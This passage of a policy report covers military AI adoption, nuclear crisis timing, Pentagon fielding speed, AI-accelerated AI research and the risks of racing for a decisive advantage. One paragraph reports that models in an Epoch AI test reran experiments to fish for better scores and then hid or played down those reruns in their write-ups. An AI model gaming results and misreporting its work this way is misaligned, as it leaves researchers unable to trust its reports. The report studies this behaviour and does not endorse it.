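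Games with human players have limits too. The players know that nobody will die, while a real president might have family in a target city, advisers who object and no sleep for two days. None of the studies by RAND, Schwartz and Horowitz, or Payne compared otherwise identical groups that had different amounts of time to decide. The most direct test of whether haste makes leaders more likely to strike would be an experiment that gave experienced teams the same evidence, but gave some five minutes to decide and others 20.

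### Whether better information calms a crisis

Optimists reply that although AI can leave leaders less time, it can also give them better information. In a 2021 article that Schwartz and Horowitz cite, Jessica Cox and Heather Williams argue that AI could make early warning more accurate, find weaknesses in a country's own command system and help verify arms control agreements. More accurate warning would produce fewer false alarms, and faster warning would leave more time to examine the remaining alarms. Cox and Williams still want people to make every decision to use nuclear weapons.

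The strongest case for this argument is the second row of the first table, where faster assessment raised the leader's decision time from 10 minutes to 16. The extra six minutes help if the leader uses them to wait for more evidence, but they disappear if the government plans to launch six minutes earlier or the opponent responds with a faster missile. Johnson (2022) is more pessimistic in *Delegating strategic decision-making to machines*. He expects AI advice to be fundamentally destabilising because it would replace human critical thinking, empathy and intuition.

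The effect of information from AI depends on what it is about. If AI shows that the other side's bombers are still on the ground, it lowers the suspicion p and makes waiting easier. If AI shows where the other side's missile submarines are, it lowers F, the damage expected from striking first. The country with this information may feel safer, but its rival has to worry about losing its submarines in a surprise attack. The same satellites and software can often do both jobs, so the rival can't be sure which one they are doing.

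AI would also be only one of several influences on a crisis. A separate RAND study for the US Air Force found that single technologies typically enable a failure of deterrence but are not its main cause, and judged the risk greatest when several technologies together worsen older sources of failure. Two governments with no quarrel could remain at peace even with very short decision times.

### Promises to keep people in control

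Schwartz and Horowitz list China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not Russia, as having made policy commitments to limit AI in nuclear command. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. At the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Russia alone opposed a passage on AI in nuclear command in earlier versions of the draft, and delegates later dropped it, according to InDepthNews. The conference ended without an agreed document, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*.

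The United States and China have gone a little further bilaterally. In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). After they met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The agreement covers far more than nuclear weapons, but humans may be "involved" in a decision without controlling it. Neither side has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)).

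Kimball calls keeping a "human in the loop" necessary but insufficient, because governments have no agreed definitions and no way to hold one another to it. A government could keep most versions of this promise while giving its president only six minutes, one screen and a single recommended option. If the promise covers only launch decisions, governments can also automate the detection and assessment on which those decisions rest. Kimball wants the nuclear powers to discuss automatic "firebreaks" that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. He also wants them to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations and to accept independent audits.

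Audits of secret command software would be hard to arrange, because no nuclear power wants a rival to study its software for weaknesses. Physical measures that slow down an attack would be easier to check. If a country stores its warheads away from its missiles, its forces need hours to mount them, and inspectors or satellites could detect the work. This gives the rival's leaders more warning, which their own software can't do once a missile is in the air. Such measures would require negotiations. In September, Kimball wrote that the Trump administration had failed to engage constructively with either China or Russia on nuclear weapons since the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February.

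## How quickly armed forces put new AI to use

AI can speed up a targeting cycle or shorten a crisis only once an armed force is using it. The fielding lag is the delay between a technology becoming available and a force using it in operations. If companies release a better model every four months, a force that takes a year to adopt each one will always be three releases behind the public, while a force that takes one month will have the newest public model three-quarters of the time.

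### From requirement to doctrine

Suppose an American headquarters wants a language model that drafts courses of action. The usual procedure has seven stages.

1. Requirement. Staff describe what they need, and senior officers approve it. For a major weapon this could take more than two years, until the Pentagon began to overhaul the process in 2025.
2. Budget. The services plan their spending about two years ahead, and Congress then has to vote the money.
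3. Contract. Officials invite bids, choose a supplier and negotiate. A small prototype may take weeks and a large competition more than a year.
4. Security approval. An official formally accepts the risk of running the software on a military network. This often takes months, and a classified network needs its own approval.
5. Testing. Engineers check that the model works, and soldiers then try it under realistic conditions. Testing can take days for software that summarises documents and years for a weapon.
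6. Training. Users can learn the controls in a few hours, but they need longer to learn when the model is likely to be wrong.
7. Doctrine. Commanders decide which jobs to give the model and who checks its work. The services then rewrite their manuals, which they usually do only every few years.

These durations are rough, and the stages can overlap. But if an office waited two years for the budget to buy a model, that model would be six releases behind before anyone signed a contract, so offices that want AI quickly usually pay for it with money they already have.

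The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that the most expensive weapon programmes now take an average of more than 12 years from start to delivery of a capability. GAO expects the average to rise because several programmes have postponed intermediate steps without changing their delivery dates.

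The Pentagon also has a faster route for prototypes and urgent equipment, which is supposed to take no more than five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes that used it started with immature technology. Of eight such programmes still on this route, seven have technology that needs further development.

Armed forces can adopt software much faster because it doesn't require production facilities such as shipyards. Under a procedure the Pentagon set up in 2020, programmes are expected to show usable software within a year of first committing money. NATO took about six months to go from describing its requirement for Maven to signing a contract in March 2025, and another 17 months to declare the system fully operational.

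| What the force wants | Time | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Major US weapon | More than 12 years | Average estimate |
| US weapon on the rapid route | 5 years | Limit |
| Software under the 2020 procedure | 1 year to first usable version | Rule |
| Maven at NATO | About 23 months, including 6 to buy it | Actual |
| Newest AI model under the January 2026 strategy | 30 days from public release | Aim |

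AI that flies aircraft or fires weapons still depends on hardware that is slow to manufacture. The US Air Force plans to have 500 of its first Collaborative Combat Aircraft by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). These drones are designed to fly alongside fighters. The target date is nine years after software first flew the X-62A against a human pilot.

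### The 30-day rule

The Department of War's January strategy was meant to remove most of this delay. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon's AI office to arrange with suppliers to get the latest models to users within 30 days of public release, and to make this a main criterion in future purchases. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that isn't set by law. An office that refuses to share data with the AI office has seven days to justify the refusal.

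Hegseth also chose seven "pace-setting projects", including a competition for drone swarms, AI agents for battle management, and GenAI.mil, which offers chatbots to the department's three million staff. The intended users of each project had to first demonstrate it within six months. Project leaders report monthly on how quickly they deploy software and how long its operating cycles take.

The strategy's most disputed claim is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue the aims its designers intended. Hegseth did not define the word and may have meant only agreement among offices. If he meant it in the research sense, he was telling staff to accept AI that sometimes does the wrong thing rather than wait.

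The board can speed up security approvals, testing under internal rules and some contracting. But it can't appropriate money or waive the operational testing that the law requires for major weapons. It also can't create computing capacity. According to Harper, James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told a conference in September that computing power was one of the department's biggest challenges, because the department can't train models on classified data in commercial data centres. He wants Congress to pay for government-owned ones.

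### The June memorandum

On 5 June 2026 President Trump extended the push to the intelligence agencies in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the memorandum as a shift from prioritizing governance to prioritizing speed of adoption. However, the memorandum also contains a good deal about testing.

By 3 September, 90 days after signing, officials had to update the directive on autonomous weapons, issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems, and plan for more computing power and a range for testing AI. By 3 October, they had to revise their purchasing rules to get the newest models from several suppliers quickly. They also had to develop a training curriculum and submit standard methods for testing AI.

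There is little public evidence about which deadlines officials met. In August, before the deadline for updating its directive on autonomous weapons, the Department of War still listed the January 2023 version in *DoW Issuances*, its list of current directives. It does not appear to have announced a new version since. Other documents are harder to trace. The testing methods, for example, go to White House officials for review before any publication, and some may be classified, so officials may have met deadlines without outsiders knowing.

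Delay in updating the directive isn't necessarily harmful. A week after the memorandum, the Democratic senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update could endanger American troops and allies if it shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement over the use of force. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, other Democrats in Congress feared that the administration wanted to weaken safety procedures.

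### What the Pentagon has achieved

The clearest success is the number of users. Maven had about 50,000 in January and more than 100,000 by September, and Mazol linked the growth to the war in Iran. In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a formal programme with its own regular place in the budget by the end of September. Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network* reports that GenAI.mil had more than 1.2 million users by April, about 40 percent of its intended users. In five weeks, users built over 100,000 AI agents for jobs such as drafting reports and analysing images.

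These figures show only that people have access to the tools and have tried them. Someone who logged in once in February may count as a user, and an agent still counts if nobody opens it after its first day. Maven's users doubled in eight months, but only after more than eight years of development on a project that began in 2017.

It is less clear whether the Pentagon is keeping to the 30-day rule. GenAI.mil started with Google's Gemini, and in May an official said that more models would arrive "within the next few months", according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). By August, GenAI.mil also offered models from OpenAI and xAI. Anyone could check compliance by comparing each model's release date with the date it reached the department's users, but the department does not seem to have published those dates.

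The demonstrations due in July seem to have gone worse. Kane and Chaudhry write that the department missed its own deadline and made no statement about the projects' status. They are the only source for this, and some projects may have met the deadline, or the demonstrations may have happened in secret. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in March that companies would demonstrate drone swarms in June. The department also announced its network of battle-management agents that month, with three regional commands as its first partners, but the announcement does not show that soldiers can use the network.

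The earlier Replicator programme is a warning that plans to field weapons quickly can fall short. In August 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks promised that it would field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within 18 to 24 months, mainly to offset China's larger forces. By January 2025 its future was in doubt, according to *The Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* (Robertson, 2025). When the deadline passed that August, the Pentagon had reportedly received only hundreds of drones. The Wall Street Journal reported that some models were unreliable and that others were too expensive or too slow to make in quantity.

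Replicator had a powerful sponsor, a firm deadline and roughly a billion dollars, so a lack of urgency at the top doesn't explain the shortfall. The programme may still have helped later ones by showing which designs and suppliers to avoid. The Pentagon now plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of a competition it held this year (Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). Replicator also planned to buy thousands, and the new plan's success will depend on deliveries.

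The department has also kept reorganising. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, partly because the purchasing system wasn't keeping up with technology, according to *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026). Two months later its planners received a memo with near-term deadlines for setting it up (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A single command could settle disputes that now hold up purchases. But its staff will spend their first months hiring and working out who is in charge of what, and the Pentagon's AI office has already been through several reorganisations since 2018.

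### Testing and the cost of delay

Critics say the Pentagon treats testing as an obstacle, and the January strategy gives some support to this view. Its passage on eliminating "blockers" lists "test and evaluation and certification" alongside contracting, hiring and other policies that slow fielding.

In 2025 Hegseth also cut nearly 100 civilian posts from the office that independently checks whether weapons work. GAO warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls" as a result (Breaking Defense, *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, 2026). By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 projects on the rapid route (Military Times, *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, 2026).

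The Pentagon also has few staff who check AI in particular. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* counts 378 uses of AI that the department had reported by February 2026. That month, the division that supports their responsible use had filled three of its ten posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). The department had finished about 55 percent of the tasks, though it had aimed to finish 76 percent by the end of September 2025. Finishing them all would not prove that the systems are safe, because the AI office has no measure of safety.

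Kane and Chaudhry argue that squeezing tests into 30 days defeats the purpose of adopting AI quickly, because operators won't trust a model whose failures nobody has documented and will work around it. After a dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon went from one approved supplier of frontier models on its most secret networks to eight, without a matching increase in its capacity to test the models. Kane and Chaudhry attribute the 30-day deadline to NSPM-11 as well, but the published text sets no such deadline. Their complaint about money is better supported, because Trump ordered standard testing methods but made the test range depend on whatever funds Congress provides.

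Supporters of speed reply that delay also leads to deaths. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Drones can kill soldiers while a working jammer is still in the laboratory, and those deaths are less likely to lead to an inquiry than deaths caused by a faulty jammer.

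Both sides are describing parts of the same calculation. Let c be the lives a new system would save each month, T the months that testing takes, q the chance that testing finds a serious fault, and H the lives that this fault would otherwise cost. Testing before fielding saves lives overall only if

q × H > c × T

Suppose a jammer would save two soldiers a month and testing it takes three months, so six soldiers would die during the wait. If testing has a 20 percent chance of finding a fault that would kill 40 people, it would save eight lives on average, and the force should test first. At 10 percent, testing would save only four, so the force should field the jammer now.

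Whether slowness is riskier therefore depends on the system. A chatbot that drafts memos can do little harm in its first month, and its users can stop using it at once. An autonomous weapon may kill the wrong people before anyone notices a fault. Cutting the number of testers makes T longer or q smaller, which helps neither side of the argument.

Testing also gets blamed for delays caused by the faults it uncovers. In December 2025 GAO noted that problems discovered during testing had contributed to delays, and recommended practices that would bring testers in earlier. A fault that could take a week to fix in a prototype might take a year to fix in a finished aircraft. More testing could therefore shorten the fielding lag if it comes early enough.

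### China's procurement records

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes much less about how its programmes perform, so researchers study what it tries to buy. In "Harnessed Lightning" (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at CSET found 343 AI-related equipment contracts among about 66,000 Chinese procurement records from 2020. Many of the suppliers were private technology companies rather than the state's big arms makers.

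A later CSET study, "Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion" (2025), by Cole McFaul and colleagues, examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts from 2023 and 2024. Military-civil fusion is China's policy of giving its armed forces access to the work of civilian firms and universities. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were firms without declared state ownership, most of them founded since 2010. State-owned defence companies and research institutes were still among the largest winners.

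So the PLA can buy from young companies, as American reformers have long wanted the Pentagon to do. The two studies can't show how fast this trade is growing, because their records were collected differently. A contract notice also doesn't show whether the product worked or any unit uses it, and the most secret purchases never appear in these records.

Chinese companies can build new models into products quickly. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and according to Reuters the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle running on DeepSeek's technology the next month. Reuters also reported that researchers at a university in Xi'an said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which would be 3,600 times faster than the 48 hours they said human planners would need. But like many of the American figures, this is a developer's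 claim about a single step. Equipping a brigade with a new vehicle also takes much more than presenting it at a launch.

Chinese officers and defence scientists are often less impressed by China's progress. "China's Military AI Roadblocks" (2024), by Sam Bresnick of CSET, reviews 59 of their journal articles. The writers worried about scarce, poor data, vulnerable networks and sensors, weak testing, and commanders who might trust AI too much or too little. Many thought the United States was ahead. They may have exaggerated the problems to win funding, just as American officials may exaggerate China's progress, but their complaints are specific and resemble those in the GAO reports.

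China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has fewer combat records for training and testing AI. Hegseth's strategy describes two decades of American operational data as an advantage that no other military can copy. The advantage may be smaller than claimed, because data on bombing militants in Iraq may not help much in a naval war around Taiwan.

This evidence suggests that both countries can get AI from civilian companies quickly but find it harder to fit that AI into their forces. None of it gives the PLA's fielding lag in months.

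### Who benefits from a military invention

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argued that inventing something first often matters less than being able to adopt it. He identified two obstacles to adoption. One is the expense, which depends on the cost of each unit and on whether civilian industry already makes something similar. The other is organisational change, such as new career paths, new training and a loss of status for the groups that used to be most important. Older organisations with fixed ideas of their main task and little habit of experimenting find this hardest.

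| | Little organisational change needed | Much organisational change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost | Spreads quickly, and the first user's advantage is short | Favours flexible organisations, even poor ones |
| High cost | Favours rich states | Spreads slowly, and the few that succeed keep their advantage |

Aircraft carriers belong in the bottom right corner. Britain built the first ones during the First World War, but the United States and Japan made better use of them. To adopt them, a navy had to pay for the ships and aircraft, promote aviators, and accept that carriers would replace battleships as its main warships.

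How hard AI is to adopt depends on how an armed force uses it. A headquarters can put a chatbot on its network cheaply and change almost nothing else, so rivals can do the same. Horowitz made a similar point in a 2018 article on AI and the balance of power. He expected first movers to gain less if civilian companies drove the technology. But a commander who wants to remake the air tasking cycle with AI has to persuade squadrons to share their records, decide who may approve what, and give some officers' jobs to software. Hegseth acknowledged this in the strategy, writing that an "AI-first" force must redesign its procedures as if today's AI had existed when people first created them.

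If Horowitz is right, a lasting advantage is most likely to come from these harder changes. The 30-day rule would do little to create one, since any force with a good supplier can get new models quickly. But it could keep a force from falling behind, because two-year-old models might not be worth reorganising around.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding finds that countries gained most from technologies such as electricity by spreading them throughout their economies, even when other countries had led in inventing them. Kane and Chaudhry apply the same reasoning to the Pentagon, and fear that without more training, staff and testing, AI will stay confined to a few enthusiastic offices. Maven's growth is some evidence against this, but its 100,000 users are only about 3 percent of the department's staff.

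In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan extend the argument to AI's effects on society in general. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on its capabilities. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

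Some features of armed forces speed their adoption of AI, while others slow it. A general can order people to use a tool, and forces that adapt slowly suffer for it in war, as in Ukraine. But a company can learn within a week whether new software increases its sales, while an army may wait years for a war to show whether its plans were good. This difference suggests that AI will spread fastest in military work that people can check, such as scheduling aircraft, writing software and tracking spare parts, and more slowly in judging an enemy's intentions.

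AI might also weaken the argument by speeding up the organisational work itself. Agents could clean up a squadron's records, write the tests for a new model and prepare the training course. In September the Pentagon introduced procedures for AI-assisted software development (Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*), which could shorten some of these jobs. AI would do less to reduce delays caused by disagreement, when a squadron doesn't want to share its records or Congress doesn't want to pay.

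## How quickly AI companies move, and what a lead in time is worth

The faster models improve, the more a delay in fielding them matters. AI companies now use their own models for much of their research, so each generation may arrive sooner than the last. A lead of a few months could then be worth far more than it used to be, both to a company and to a state that can use that company's models.

### How a company speeds itself up

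A researcher at an AI company picks an idea, such as a new way to train a model on its own mistakes. Someone writes the code, runs an experiment on a cluster of AI chips and studies the results. If the change helps at a small scale, the company tries it at a larger one and may include it in the next big training run. The resulting model helps with the next round of research.

AI agents speed up coding and analysis, but the experiments take just as long to run on the same chips. Suppose one round takes ten days: four for coding and analysis, five for computing and one for deciding what to try next. If agents do the coding and analysis ten times faster, the round takes 6.4 days, so the company completes only about 1.6 times as many rounds in the same period, which is another example of Amdahl's law. To go faster, the company needs more chips, experiments that use less computing, or better choices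 about which experiments to run.

Agents can already help to make experiments use less computing time. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot didn't include people working without AI, so it doesn't measure the full benefit of AI.

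Overall progress speeds up much less than the researchers do. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

Rate of research progress = √(labour × computing power)

If computing power stays the same, doubling the speed of research takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Models also improve because companies spend more computing power on training them, which better research doesn't speed up. Cotra therefore estimates that doubling the overall pace of progress would require research to go two to three times as fast, with four to nine times the labour. She raises this to about ten because a company that works faster also uses up the easy ideas sooner. She calls the figure very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about 12.

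The best evidence that this is happening is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

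Outsiders can't check this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also couldn't compare Anthropic with an identical company that didn't use AI. The acceleration may also be narrower than it looks, since Epoch AI, a research group, found it mainly in programming and mathematics. Models are easier to train in those fields because software can check their answers automatically.

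### What agents can do without help

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the company's research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

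A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed on 18 November. It estimates how many delegated research tasks agents finished without anyone stepping in.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. Some of this gain may have come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over, since the mix of tasks also changed.

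*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that AI agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed about three-quarters of those that involved writing complex code for running finished models. The median researcher's agent use cost $2,400 a day at list prices, and the heaviest users' cost up to $23,000.

The Rundown AI reports that agents now run for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, but running time is a poor measure of the quality of their work. OpenAI's researchers complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgement. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, though they said agents had helped with key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. At Anthropic, Claude led 26 percent of AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" means it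 completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself provided some of the ratings behind this figure.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models could do the whole job of AI research, including coming up with the idea. The organisers chose a recent training method, invented by people, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. They gave 3,000 hours of chip time each, but no internet access, to two models that had never seen this method, and asked them for a new one that would beat a strong existing baseline.

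GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15 percent after the researchers adjusted for this and excluded gains that broke the task's rules. Claude Fable 5 achieved almost nothing. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described some of these reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The models hid or played down the reruns in their write-ups, so the researchers had to check every result. Two newer models probably knew the human method from their training data but still failed to match it fully, so carrying out a good idea was an obstacle as well as finding one.

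The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because the human method had already succeeded and been published, and nobody knows how many human teams with the same 3,000 hours would have found anything as good. Still, the result fits METR's finding better than it may seem to. Anthropic's researchers can supply the ideas and throw out the bad results while agents do much of the rest, whereas the models in Epoch's test had to do everything. METR's staff found the same weakness when they asked models to design new evaluations and considered none of those evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

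### How fast the time horizon is growing

METR measures the time horizon at a 50 percent success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, estimates that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are mostly software. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

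The doubling time depends on which years and tasks METR includes. In January METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put it at 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that allowing for uncertainty of this kind changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but that the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

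Horizons are much shorter in everyday work. OpenAI's agents finished just under half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October, far short of 27 hours. The gap widens if users need more reliability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the lengths of task that AI can complete 80 percent of the time. He extrapolated METR's trend to September and got 26.7 hours, which is 133 times his central estimate for real work inside OpenAI. That ratio puts his estimate at about 12 minutes. When he compared the same models, the ratio was 33. Naam discusses the objection that part of the difference may come from tasks nobody could have completed. He also argues that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations imply.

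### From months to capability

If the leader and the follower are on the same exponential trend, a simple formula turns a lead in time into a lead in capability:

Ratio of capabilities = 2^(lead / doubling time)

Suppose company A is six months ahead of company B and the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Six months is 1.67 doublings, so A's best model can handle tasks about 3.2 times as long as B's can (2^1.67 ≈ 3.2).

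| Doubling time | 1-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 months (METR's trend since 2019) | 1.1 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| 3.6 months (METR, November 2026) | 1.2 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 1.8 months (if progress became twice as fast) | 1.5 | 10 | 102 |

The bottom row shows why faster research matters to rivals. Even if a company stays exactly six months behind, the leader's advantage grows from about 3 times to 10.

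The formula can also be used to estimate how much a force loses by adopting models late. A force that uses new models a month after release, as the Pentagon intends to, works with about five-sixths of the best available time horizon, and one that takes a year works with a tenth. A force that waited two years for its budget, then bought the model that was current when it first asked, would have about a hundredth.

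An error that makes every model's horizon too long or too short by the same factor cancels out of these ratios. The ratios still depend on the doubling time being right and the trend continuing. Equal ratios also may not mean equal gains. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

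Military power also doesn't rise in proportion to a model's time horizon. Sometimes a longer horizon gives an army no advantage, as when its software already finds more targets than its aircraft can strike, which seems to have been the case in Iran. In other work, a modest lead may be decisive because the weaker model can't finish the job at all. On the hardest of AISI's simulated company networks, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol never completed the attack, while GPT-6.2 Astra completed it every time. The military value of a lead therefore depends on which military tasks the stronger model can do and the weaker one can't, and a single ratio doesn't show that.

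### The gap between American and Chinese models

In early 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. AISI estimates a similar gap of four to seven months for open models, the best of which are mostly Chinese. If the length of the tasks that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, a gap of that size means American models can handle tasks 2.2 to 3.8 times as long as Chinese models can.

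These estimates compare models that outsiders can test. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's acceleration becomes clear only when its internal models are included, and Chinese companies may be holding models back too. If two countries have equally good models, the one with enough chips to run ten times as many copies has an advantage. American export controls have limited China's supply of the most advanced chips.

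A country's armed forces may not benefit from its companies' lead if they adopt new models slowly:

Lead in use = companies' lead + rival's fielding lag − own fielding lag

Suppose American models are five months ahead, the Pentagon takes 12 months to field one, and the PLA takes four. The Pentagon would then be three months behind in use (5 + 4 − 12 = −3), and the PLA's models would be about 1.8 times as capable. Both fielding times are invented, because nobody has published the real ones. When leads are this short, slow purchasing could easily erase them, as research on the spread of technologies would predict.

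### Could a lead become decisive?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. He thought the likelihood of such a lead depended mainly on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, compared with the gap between the leading projects. A project six months ahead would complete a three-week transition before any rival began, but if the transition took ten years, several projects would go through it at the same time.

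Automated research makes the first case more likely because it could shorten the transition and lengthen the lead. Suppose the leader is six months ahead when its models double its pace, so that its time horizon doubles every 1.8 months while its rival's still doubles every 3.6. After six months, the leader's horizon is ten times as long as its rival's, and the rival would need a year to reach the leader's current level. After another six months, the leader's horizon is 32 times as long and its lead is 18 months. The race between drones and jammers in Ukraine had no such effect, because a better drone doesn't help to design the next one.

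This calculation holds only if the rival gains nothing from the leader's progress, and in practice the rival would gain a good deal. Once a company shows that something works, others know where to look, and they can train their own models on its model's answers. They can also hire its researchers, download any weights that it or a close competitor publishes, or steal the weights it keeps private. Weights are files, so a thief who copies them removes the lead in that model at once, though the thief still needs chips to run it. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, using an American design that spies had supplied. Even during those four years, the American monopoly was not a decisive advantage, partly because the United States had few bombs for most of that time.

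The need to manufacture weapons further limits the advantage of a lead, because software capability can double every few months while a factory of fixed size adds the same number of weapons each month. Suppose AI designs a much better missile, the rival copies the design six months later, and each side makes 50 a month. At the end of its first year of production, the leader has 600 missiles and its rival has 300. Two years later, they have 1,800 and 1,500. The leader is still 300 missiles ahead, but it now has 1.2 times as many as its rival, down from twice as many.

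AI might speed up the factories too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes two researchers, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade" is likely if nobody agrees to slow down. At that rate, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace. The paper also cites sceptics, who reply that even brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production.

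A decisive advantage over a nuclear power would also require removing that power's ability to retaliate. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, or design an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) devised them. An opponent can add decoys, move its launchers more often or build more warheads than the defence can handle, often before the new defence is complete.

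A six-month lead looks too short to win a contest that depends on ships, missiles and satellites. This is less certain when software alone can do the damage, as in an attack on command networks, because programs can be copied without a factory. Nobody can say with confidence what a system far more capable than today's could do in such cases. States may also act on the fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage, even if none is possible, and Rendall and colleagues warn that this fear could make them quick to use force in a crisis.

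### What racing does to safety

Companies that fear losing may skip safety work to save time. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed this in "Racing to the Precipice" (2013), which presented one of the first mathematical models of an AI race. In their model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. More safety means slower progress, so the team with the highest skill minus s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing.

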